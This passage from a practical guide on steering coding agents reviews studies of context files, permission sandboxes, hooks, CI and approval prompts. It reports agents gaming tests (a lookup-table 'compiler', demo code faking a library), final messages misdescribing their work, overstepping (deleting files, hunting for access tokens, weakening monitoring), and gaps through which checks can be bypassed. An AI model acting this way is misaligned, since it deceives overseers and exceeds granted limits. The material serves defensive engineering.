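If agents tend to follow a rule either always or never, a team can find the ignored rules by checking each one against a few commits. For example, the shop's developer could search the agent's last five changes for `datetime.now()`. If the agent had followed that rule, this would be little evidence that it follows the other three.

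### Length, position and long sessions

Real projects differ in too many ways to show which features of a context file matter, so McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, varied the features one at a time. He ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions on five coding tasks. In all but the control sessions, the context file included an instruction to start every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. None of the 1,669 functions in the control sessions had the comment, so any that appeared in the other sessions were a response to the instruction.

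| What varied | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| File of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Instruction at the top, in the middle or at the end | 67.7%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Instructions in one, two or four files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Second file without or with a contradicting rule | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A further analysis gave evidence that length and contradiction had no effect. For position and number of files, the experiment could rule out only differences larger than about six percentage points.

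The task mattered much more. The agent marked 71.3% of functions when it built a new dashboard, but only 45.1% when it restructured an existing sidebar. The sidebar task was the only one that mainly involved changing existing code, so it's unclear whether such work lowers compliance in general.

Each additional function in a session also lowered the odds that the agent would follow the rule, by 5.6% on average. If the agent marks 80% of functions at some point in a session (odds of 4 to 1), it would mark about 69% ten functions later (odds of about 2.25 to 1).

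Results varied widely around this average. The odds fell by 17% per function on the dashboard task but did not decline steadily on a task that added a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs confirmation in a new experiment.

Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and current models may comply more often. With the standard file, the newer Opus 4.7 marked 82.0% of the functions it wrote, although it also ran in a newer version of Claude Code with different settings. The rule was also unusually easy to understand and apply, and a more demanding one may be harder for agents to follow.

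The coupon needs only a few functions, so the decline hardly matters. Adding a second currency could take dozens of functions, so it would make sense to split the work into several sessions and check the code from the end of each most carefully.

### Whether context files improve the result

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of agent and model with and without context files. They used 300 problems from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects had no such files, so the agents generated them. They also built a set of 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had added their own files. On this second set they could compare three conditions:

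| Share of the 138 tasks solved | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by about 2. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference of about 4 points between the two kinds of file was significant (p = 0.038). On SWE-bench Lite, generated files lowered success by 0.5 points, which was not significant. The current version of the study doesn't support the claim that context files tend to reduce success, though some later papers, including McMillan's, cite an earlier version as evidence for it.

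The effect on cost was much clearer. Generated files raised it by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. The agents were evidently using the files, since they called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and searched and read more of the project, but this extra work rarely turned a failure into a success. When the researchers removed the testing instructions from the generated files, GPT-5.2's average cost on the new tasks fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success.

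Agents seem to use named tools more reliably than they followed the instructions in Voria and colleagues' study. A tool's name may be easier to act on because it helps with something the agent was already going to do, such as running the tests.

Overviews of a project's structure didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner, although three of the four models put one in nearly every file they generated. The generated files mostly repeat existing documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues repeated the test with all other documentation deleted and without Claude Code, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A generated file may be worthwhile for a project that has no other documentation.

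These results don't settle whether the shop's four lines are useful. A task counted as solved if the code passed the tests, and code that uses `datetime.now()` where the team wants `shop_now()` may still pass. All the tasks were also in Python, and the models can already use its common tools and conventions without instructions.

A context file can also affect speed. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from 10 projects, with and without the project's `AGENTS.md`. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99 (28.6% less), and the median output was 16.6% shorter. The researchers checked a sample of 50 tasks to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt, but didn't test whether the code was correct.

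The shorter runs in this study may be compatible with the higher costs in the other. Time and output fell, but the median amount of input, which makes up most of the tokens, barely changed. The pull requests were also small, with at most 100 changed lines. Perhaps an instruction file reduces searching on a small, clear task and leads to extra testing on a harder one, but neither study tested this explanation.

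Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared two agents on real tasks from three Python projects. Each agent attempted every task three times without a context file, three times with the whole file in its prompt, and three times with documentation pages that it could open when needed:

| Share of runs that passed | No file | Whole file | Pages on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 15 tasks | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
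| Codex, 17 tasks | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even an effect of 30 percentage points. The near misses, attempts that failed between one and four tests, are more informative. One task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent found the right rule in the code but connected the check incorrectly. These were mistakes of design and execution, and giving the agent more facts about the project would not have prevented them.

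The file did change how Claude worked on one project, where it included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average duration fell from about 45 to 34 minutes. Khatri observed this in only a handful of tasks, after the main analysis, but the warning plausibly explains the change, and adding one takes little effort.

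Covering more topics doesn't reliably help either. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had two models write `AGENTS.md` files for five tiny Python libraries. They tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of content, including an overview, function descriptions and testing advice. The model that wrote each file then had to rebuild the library from that file alone.

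GPT-5.4's versions passed all the original tests in 12.99% of cases, and Gemma 4's never did. The most successful files contained only one to three kinds of content. This is weak evidence, because each combination ran only once per library and model, and rebuilding a library from a description has little in common with changing an existing shop.

### When the file is out of date

Suppose the shop's code used to store prices as decimal dollars and now uses whole cents, but the context file still describes the old format. Xu and Wu cite an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues with this kind of conflict, in which the agents followed the file and wrote decimal arithmetic that didn't fit the existing code.

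Outdated files are probably common. In a study of 441 company repositories that Xu and Wu also cite, 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed after their first commit. Some of those may still be correct, but a second study found that instruction files in 23.0% of 356 public repositories referred to code that no longer existed.

For their own experiment, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently used one convention and the context file prescribed another. In one project, the code recorded messages with Python's logging tools, while the file called for `print()`. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each had to add a feature that involved four or five such choices.

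The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

The researchers repeated the runs with one extra sentence in the developer's personal context file, which applies to all projects. The added sentence tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if documentation and code disagree, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply.

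| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Runs in which Codex rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

Both agents also reported the conflicts they found in every run, which gives the team a list of lines to correct.

Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how models learn to rank their inputs. Training teaches them to put instructions above tool output, so that a command hidden in a web page can't take control of the agent. The agent receives the context file as an instruction and the code as output from a file-reading tool. The added sentence is also an instruction, so an agent that follows the code is now obeying its instructions.

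These agents followed their files far more consistently than those in Voria and colleagues' study. The agents here were newer, and each had one short task in a small project. The unreliable scripts may also have missed some cases in the earlier commits where agents did follow their files.

The sentence could mislead an agent when the code is out of date, because in every test project the code was right and the file was wrong. Suppose the shop has just introduced `shop_now()`, and most of its code still calls `datetime.now()`. An agent given the sentence might copy the old calls. Developers should then note in the context file that the old calls remain and that new code must use `shop_now()`.

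A spec also conflicts with the existing code, since it describes a change that nobody has made yet. The sentence covers only conventions, so an agent should still implement the spec. A team can make this explicit by adding that specs and approved tests take precedence over existing code.

### Advice for writing the file

The table gives the basis for common advice. "Custom" marks advice without direct support from these studies.

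| Advice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Name the exact commands and tools | Agents used uv almost only when the file named it (Gloaguen and colleagues) |
| Leave out overviews and anything the documentation already covers | Overviews didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner (same study) |
| Write the file yourself if the project has other documentation | Developers' files did better than generated ones, except when the researchers deleted the documentation (same study) |
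| State which tests are slow | Claude ran the full suite less often, on one project (Khatri) |
| Correct outdated lines, and tell the agent to follow the code if the two disagree | A large effect with two current agents (Xu and Wu) |
| Check each rule against recent commits | Agents mostly followed a rule always or never (Voria and colleagues) |
| Split long jobs into several sessions | Compliance fell within sessions, but nobody planned that comparison (McMillan) |
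| Write one concrete, checkable action per line | Custom: Anthropic and Voria and colleagues recommend it, but none of these studies compared wordings |
| Keep the file under 200 lines | Custom: Anthropic's advice; length had no detectable effect on compliance (McMillan) or success (Gloaguen and colleagues) |
| Use headings and bullet points | Custom: Anthropic's advice |
| Remove contradictory rules | Custom: Anthropic's advice; the one contradiction that McMillan tested had no effect |
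| Add a line when the agent repeats a mistake | Custom: Anthropic's advice |
| State when the agent should stop and ask | Custom |

Some of the usual advice, such as keeping the file short and the instructions specific, makes sense for other reasons. A developer can read a short file in a minute and notice that a line is out of date. A reviewer can search the code to check whether the agent obeyed "never call `datetime.now()`", but both the agent and the reviewer have to guess what "handle dates carefully" means.

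## Enforcing limits with tools instead of text

The shop's context file has a line against editing anything in `tests/approved/`, but an agent can ignore it and edit the tests anyway, because text in a file doesn't change what the agent's tools can do. If the team makes the folder read-only, the edit fails. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) put a filter in front of a mock service to block forbidden requests. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps, some with a rules file and some without, and the filter blocked every attempt. The study was too small to show whether the rules file reduced attempts.

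Tool-enforced limits take work to set up, so they make most sense where a program can detect a breach that would do lasting damage or otherwise go unnoticed, such as deleting customer data or editing an approved test. A rule that code must be easy to read is a poor fit, because no program can reliably judge readability.

### How often agents overstep

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, built about 7,400 small tasks from 115 real projects. The agent had to write a missing function, move or delete code, or run or test a function. Ten measures count violations at the level of code, files and system, and an eleventh counts failed tasks. A program compares code and files before and after the run. A language model reads the logs to judge the system measures, task success and whether the agent read the right files. The table gives the highest rates for six kinds of overstepping:

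| Level | Violation | Highest rate | Agent and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Changed the docstring of the function it had to write | 59.33% | OpenHands, GPT-5 |
| Code | Changed a function in a file-management task, such as moving it | 38.00% | OpenHands, GPT-5 |
| File | Left behind files that nobody requested | 79.00% | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 |
| File | Modified unrelated files | 30.00% | OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
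| File | Deleted files without a request | 24.00% | smolagents, GPT-5 |
| System | Changed the environment, for example by installing packages | 53.00% | OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash |

The paper lists the 59.33% under unintended changes to function bodies, but in these tasks the measure covers only the docstring, the description at the top of a function, because the agent had to write the code below it. A reworded docstring is usually a smaller fault than altered code, though it can matter if it contains the requirement. Only 18% of the same runs failed the task, so at least 41% changed the docstring and still completed it. That figure is rough because the model that judged task success agreed with human annotators only 72% of the time. The 79% is also less serious than it sounds, because many of the extra files were leftover test scripts.

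Do and colleagues then tried several remedies with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One added rules to the prompt, such as to inspect the relevant files first. Another gave the agent five special tools, including one that can change only a single function. Their full remedy, CODE-KIT, uses a second model to choose the rules and tools the task needs.

| Average over the 11 measures | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
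| No remedy | 12.77% | 18.19% |
| Rules in the prompt | 13.02% | 17.04% |
| All five tools | 10.54% | 15.79% |
| CODE-KIT | 6.11% | 12.31% |

The rules alone made little difference. CODE-KIT cut the average by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands, but about half of that reduction came from fewer failed tasks and better choices of files to read. The rate of unwanted changes to functions fell from 11.94% to 0.33% in smolagents, but only from 16.89% to 10.66% in OpenHands. OpenHands kept its general editor and shell, so the agent could bypass the special tools. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may overstep less, but safe tools can't enforce limits if the agent also has unrestricted ones.

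### File permissions and sandboxes

Limits set at the level of the operating system also apply to shell commands and to scripts that the agent writes. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes how Codex assigns each path one of three levels: `read`, `write` or `deny`, which blocks reading too. A rule for a narrower path overrides one for a broader path. The shop's settings could look like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

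[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"tests/approved" = "read"
".github" = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The built-in `:workspace` profile lets the agent write anywhere in the project. The last three lines make the approved tests and the CI configuration read-only and hide the files that hold passwords. The agent can read and run the approved tests but can't weaken them.

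A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. OpenAI runs Codex in one with network access off by default. A team can allow individual domains, such as the package index from which the shop's tool uv downloads libraries.

Restrictions like these help even when an agent means no harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that took too much initiative. One tried to change the structure of a production database. Another got a login error and searched configuration files for other access tokens. A sandbox that can't reach the production database prevents the first incident, and blocking access to files that contain credentials makes the second much harder.

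A sandbox doesn't check whether a permitted action belongs to the task. An agent asked to work on an online shop's coupons could also rewrite the shop's shipping code if the sandbox allows edits to both. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described agents that did more than asked while staying inside the permitted workspace.

### Hooks and linters

A hook can apply a more specific rule. It is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before a command or after an edit. According to Anthropic's *Hooks guide*, Claude Code passes the details of the planned action to the script and blocks the action if the script ends with exit code 2. The model then receives the hook's message in place of the command's result and can try something else, as *YUL* (2026) describes. OpenHands, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor also offer hooks, according to *From Agent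 Output to Authorized Transition* (2026).

After an edit, a hook can run a formatter or a linter. For a rule that no standard linter knows, a few lines of shell script may be enough. This one looks for direct clock calls in the shop's code:

```bash
if grep -rnE 'datetime\.now\(|date\.today\(' shop \
     --include='*.py' --exclude=clock.py >&2; then
  echo "Use shop_now() from clock.py instead." >&2
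  exit 2
fi
```

The harness can run the script whenever the agent tries to finish. If the script finds a forbidden call, the agent gets the file, the line number and the advice, and has to keep working.

A hook attached only to the editing tools misses files that the agent changes through shell commands. Searching the whole project avoids this common gap, so Anthropic recommends a scan at the end of each turn. For hard limits, it recommends the permission system.

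Hooks can also fail silently. If a hook crashes with an exit code other than 2, Claude Code by default usually lets the action proceed. The shop's script can fail in a similar way. If someone renames the `shop` folder, the search finds nothing and the check always passes. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns developers' corrections into checks and tries each check on three to nine cases before using it, including code that follows the rule, code that breaks it and code to which it doesn't apply. For the shop's script, a sample file containing `datetime.now()` would reveal the broken search.

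### CI outside the agent's reach

Hooks often run on the same machine as the agent, and the agent may have enough access to change them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring. CI can repeat the important checks on a separate machine.

The separation is incomplete if CI takes its tests and settings from the proposed change, because the agent may have edited them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, suggests having a test gate read its fixed conditions from outside the change. The shop's CI would copy `tests/approved/` and its own configuration from the main branch before each run.

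Jarmak also ties each result to one exact version of the code, so a pass no longer counts after even a small edit. If the test machine breaks down, the result should be "indeterminate", and CI should repeat the test before anyone asks the agent for a repair. Such breakdowns are a real problem. In a study by Ge and Zhang that Jarmak cites, developers of 1,960 Java projects reran 3.2% of their builds, and 67.73% of those builds gave a different result on the same code. The rate for all builds is probably much lower, because developers mostly rerun builds that look suspicious.

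CI normally checks only the finished change. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' work against the written rules of 12 projects. In runs that solved the problem, 50.3% of the violations were in how the agent worked rather than in the finished change, such as committing without first running the tests. Only a hook or a log of the agent's actions can catch these violations.

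### Turning sentences into checks

Writing a check for every rule by hand is slow. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, presents a tool that generates checks from an instruction file:

1. A parser splits the file into single statements and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" should apply only to backend tests.
2. A language model rewrites each statement as a rule that makes sense by itself.
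3. The model sorts the rules by the kind of check they need.
4. Claude Code writes the checks, and the tool tries out those that are programs. Developers can read, edit or disable any check before use.
5. The checks run while the agent works and report the broken rule, usually with its location, so that the agent can correct the violation.

The table shows the four kinds of check, with examples based on the instruction file of Microsoft's editor VS Code. The last column gives the number of checks of each kind in Sharma's experiment, which used projects other than VS Code.

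| Rule about | Example | How the check works | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Never use `npm run compile` | A script with the program's name intercepts the command | 296 |
| Code patterns | Prefer `async/await` to `then` calls | A search of the code's grammatical structure | 241 |
| Architecture | New files in `workbench/` must go in certain subfolders | A map of files and of which ones import each other | 158 |
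| Design principles | Don't use another component's storage keys | A language model judges the change and can only issue a warning | 93 |

Sharma generated instruction files for 12 Python projects from their existing documentation and settings. An agent running GPT-5.2 then attempted 300 problems from SWE-bench Lite. The share of its final patches that were free of violations was 67.0% with only the instruction file and 88.3% with ContextCov and up to five rounds of correction. ContextCov's own checks produced both figures, so they measure how often the agent satisfied the checks, which may differ from how often it followed the rules. People reviewed 384 violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code and judged 82.8% to be real.

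A third set-up used a model as critic and reached 50.3%. That figure may be an error, because the paper gives the same count, 151 of 300, for the critic's own verdicts on this set-up's patches.

The agent solved 172 problems (57.3%) with ContextCov and 159 (53.0%) with the file alone (p = 0.031). The extra rounds don't obviously explain the gain, since the agent with the critic also had five rounds and solved 157. Sharma did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the improvement is uncertain, but there is no sign that the checks reduced correctness overall. The median run time rose from 185 to 240 seconds.

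### Which instructions resist conversion

Dang and colleagues give a better idea of how many written rules a program can check. They extracted 1,759 rules from the contributor documentation of their 12 projects. Only 989 applied to the agent's work and could be checked by a program from the evidence left behind. Of these, 166 were recommendations, and the researchers turned the other 823 into checks. Only 294 checks test exactly what the rule requires, for example that the first line of a commit message stays within a limit of 71 characters. The other 529 look for a visible sign that the agent followed the rule.

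These approximations vary in quality. The web framework Django's convention is to write the first line of a commit message in the past tense. The check accepts verbs that end in "-ed" or appear in a list of 118 irregular forms, and its results matched a human reader's on 99.6% of 3,661 commits. The machine-learning library scikit-learn requires developers to list outdated functions in its reference documentation. That check only confirms that someone edited the list, so it passes even if they add the wrong name.

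The shop's four lines show a similar range:

| Line in the context file | Enforcement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests with `uv run pytest` | A hook blocks plain `pytest` and returns the right command | A script starts pytest in another way |
| Get the time from `shop_now()` | The search above, as a hook and in CI | The code reads the clock through a function missing from the search |
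| Do not edit `tests/approved/` | Read-only folder, with a separate copy in CI | The code handles only the tested cases |
| If an approved test contradicts the spec, stop and ask | None, stays as text | The agent misses or ignores the contradiction |

The last line is hard to turn into an automated check because the check would have to interpret the meaning of both the test and the spec. Protecting the tests makes this line more important, because the agent can no longer correct a wrong test itself.

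The three enforced lines should stay in the file so that the agent doesn't have to discover each rule by breaking it. Voria and colleagues likewise recommend combining written instructions with automatic checks. They also advise reviewing generated checks before relying on them, since many of their own scripts were wrong.

### Asking a person first

Whether an agent should act without approval sometimes depends on the situation. The coupon change needs a new database column for the expiry date. The agent can freely add it to a test copy of the database, but a person should decide when to change the live one. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the same division, in which low-risk actions go ahead and higher-risk ones stop for review.

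Asking users for approval works poorly when the requests are too frequent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

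The testers worked in a prepared environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval. But practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure.

Some approval requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` allows whatever that script contains.

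Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model review risky actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In an earlier test on real actions, it blocked 0.4% of the ordinary ones but missed 17% of the 52 cases in which an agent had gone too far. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns control to a person. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

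Fewer, more meaningful approval requests may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may need more correction, but they are also easier to judge than one command among dozens. The shop could let the agent run tests and edit code without asking, and have it request approval once, with a plain description of the database change and how to undo it.

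### Blocked work and checks that become targets

Strict checks also stop legitimate work. ContextCov applies ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three competing package managers everywhere, even if the developer meant only one folder. The shop's search would reject a script that reads the clock to measure how fast a page loads. If the owner extends SPRING10 to 7 July, the approved midnight test becomes wrong, and a person has to update it because the agent can't.

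Sandboxes also need upkeep, because each new tool or network address requires another setting. It is hard to say how much work such limits interrupt. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions at one company, but not how many of those blocks were justified.

An agent that edits until a check passes may also satisfy the check without following the rule. For example, the shop's search doesn't look for `datetime.fromtimestamp(time.time())`, which reads the server's clock and can bring back the time-zone error. Similarly, Jarmak warns that if a pipeline reruns an unreliable check until it passes and doesn't record the attempts, it will accept some changes by luck.

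Jarmak proposes adding a second check that the agent can't influence and that detects a different kind of failure. Asking another model for the same judgment adds little. For the coupon, the second check could be an acceptance test in the protected folder. It would set the server's clock to 3 a.m. UTC on 1 July, which is 11 p.m. on 30 June in New York, and place an order with SPRING10. If the checkout charges the full price, the test fails, whichever function the code uses to read the clock.

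## When code passes the tests but misses the requirement

An agent can finish with every test passing and the requirement still unmet. Researchers often call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure stands for. The term covers at least four different failures:

| Failure | What it could look like in the shop |
|---|---|
| Tampering with tests | The agent changes the expected price in the midnight test from 5000 to 4500 |
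| Hard-coding expected answers | `apply_coupon` returns 5000 for exactly the total, code and time in the test, and never checks the expiry date |
| Building features that work alone but not together | Coupon expiry works and saved carts work, but a saved cart keeps an expired discount |
| Putting the tested behaviour in the wrong place | The owner wants a coupon module for both the website and a phone app, but the agent writes the expiry check into the website, where the tests run |

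A read-only test folder prevents the tampering but none of the other three. The saved cart is the hardest to notice, because each piece of code looks reasonable. Suppose that the agent puts the expiry check in the checkout page:

```python
def enter_code(cart, code, now):         # checkout page
    if has_expired(code, now):
        return "This coupon has expired"
    cart.total = apply_coupon(cart.total, code)

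def pay_saved_cart(cart):                # saved-carts page
    charge(cart.customer, cart.total)
```

One test enters SPRING10 at the checkout on 1 July and checks for the message. Another saves a cart, reopens it and checks that the items and the total are the same. Both tests pass, but a customer who enters the code on 30 June, saves the cart and pays on 2 July still gets the discount, which violates requirement 5. To catch this, a test has to enter the code, save the cart and move the clock forward before paying.

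### Features that work alone but not together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in large programs by having agents build 30 pieces of software from scratch. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, which takes about 1,500 lines in the reference version. The largest is the core of an operating system, which takes about 110,000.

Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests, which check one feature at a time. It never sees the held-out tests, which combine the same features as a real user would. The held-out tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and the reference version passes both sets. The measure is the difference between the two results:

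gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

A program that passes every visible test and 80% of the held-out tests has a gap of 20 points. A small gap doesn't mean the program is good, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

The experiment comprised about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. An outer loop sent the agent back to improve its program, guided by the visible tests. Nearly all models ended with almost perfect scores on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests differed widely. Weaker models tended to have larger gaps between the two scores, and even the strongest models had some gap. With Claude Code, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 points under each of three kinds of outer loop.

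The gap also grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, the value that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference version, or about 8 points for each doubling. Individual runs varied a lot around this trend (R² = 0.21), so length alone is a poor predictor. The largest gap was 21 points in tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks over 25,000 lines.

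Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of connections between features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 20 features form 190, so tests of single features cover less and less of what can go wrong. The benchmark's design probably adds to the effect. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests and the long ones 54, although the long programs were about nine times the size. A team that writes more tests as its software grows might see a smaller increase. The long tasks also included more compilers and emulators, which may be harder for reasons other than length.

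Two runs had large gaps for entirely different reasons. In the first, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code, here in the language C, into instructions that a computer can run. The agent took a shortcut:

1. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler on the same machine, and recorded what they printed.
2. It stored these results in a table of 2,900 lines, each under a short fingerprint of the program's source code.
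3. Its "compiler" computes the fingerprint of whatever program it receives, looks up the stored result and produces code that prints it.

The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The outer loop selected the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. Any repair loop that keeps whichever version has passed the most visible tests has the same weakness.

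The second run produced an SQL database, which stores tables and answers queries about them. The agent wrote separate code for choosing columns, joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each piece passed its own tests, but the database scored 100% on the visible set and 35% on the held-out set because the pieces shared no record of which columns existed. A query that joined employees with departments and then grouped the results by department failed because the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from the join. Zhao and colleagues write that this agent was not deliberately cheating.

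Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Most of the faulty programs missed edge cases or had features that didn't work together, and weaker models produced more programs with disconnected features.

Showing the agent some tests that combine features had mixed results. Measured on the same held-out tests as before, the gap on the SQL task fell from 35 to 9 points. On the C compiler it widened by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such tests help when an agent is able to connect the features but has had no reason to. In the compiler, the extra tests placed conflicting demands on closely connected code.

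The SQL figures are rough because that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each counts for about 9 points in a single run. The gap would also shrink if the harder visible tests lowered the visible score, even if the database did not improve.

An agent's review of its own work is not a reliable substitute for better tests. In an earlier study, included as an appendix to their paper, Zhao and colleagues had models speed up code for graphics processors and improve programs for problems such as scheduling and packing. They counted a run as reward hacking if the visible measure improved but a more realistic one didn't. In one set-up, the model had to check for reward hacking whenever its visible score reached a new best. With this check, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the 43 speed-up tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the ten other problems.

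### A working demo and an unused library

Combined tests don't help when the tested behaviour is in the wrong place, because the software behaves correctly in every case the tests cover. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied this problem at Microsoft in *Building to the Test*. Agents had to rebuild a web page table, written with a framework called React, as a library for another framework, Angular. A library is code that other programs can call. This one had to let users select and sort rows, resize columns and navigate by keyboard. The working React version served as the specification, which left little room for misunderstanding.

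A set of 222 browser tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. A library runs only when a program calls it, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to call the library. In runs where the agent had access to the tests, it also had to build the demo.

The agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5. Each attempted the task three times under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them and see each test's name and result, but not its code, and the prompt described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third condition used a looser prompt without this warning. The table gives the number of tests passed in each run, and the number of runs in which at least one of the library's four main parts was missing or unused:

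| Condition | Claude: tests passed | Claude: runs with a faulty library | GPT: tests passed | GPT: runs with a faulty library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests and warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests, looser prompt | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. They checked their work with their own unit tests, which didn't cover clicking and dragging in a browser. One agent considered a browser test but decided against it because its unit tests covered the logic. The researchers later wrote a demo for each of these libraries so they could score it.

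When the agent had access to the tests, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but 7 of the 12 had a faulty library. In these runs, the agent wrote some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo. The run that scored 161 never ran the tests, and its library resembled those from the first condition.

Ma and colleagues first traced which parts of each library the demo called. They found that 8 parts were missing and 12 appeared to be dead, meaning they existed but the demo never used them. To confirm this, they replaced the central function of each dead part with one that does nothing and reran the tests. The results stayed the same for all 12, while the same change to three working parts, made for comparison, caused test failures in each case. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after the change, so the demo must have contained its own resizing code. With a Claude library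 that the demo did use, only 17 of the 29 tests passed after the same change.

This check is a form of mutation testing that makes a very large change to the code, but here, if the tests still passed after the change, they were running other code. In the shop, the developer could make the new module treat every coupon as valid and rerun the acceptance tests. If the test for an expired coupon still passes, the website has its own expiry check, and the phone app will probably accept the expired SPRING10 coupon in July.

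The agents' final messages did not reveal the problem. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent put everything into a single 1,758-line file without any library, but its final message listed standalone table components among the work done. In another, the agent wrote while working that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

The warning may have helped Claude, which produced faulty libraries only under the looser prompt, but it did little for GPT-5.5. The warning's effect remains uncertain because the looser prompt also left out other guidance and each condition had only three runs. Even when Claude's libraries worked, access to the tests changed what it delivered. All three of its runs without the tests included a file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 files of unit tests, while none of its six runs with the tests included either.

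The study covers one task and one agent product, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. It also suggests a simple precaution, which Ma and colleagues didn't try. The team, rather than the agent, can write the demo and make it read-only, so that the agent can pass the tests only through the library. A similar precaution for the shop's coupon module would be to run the same expiry test through both the website and the phone app.

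### When a test contradicts the specification

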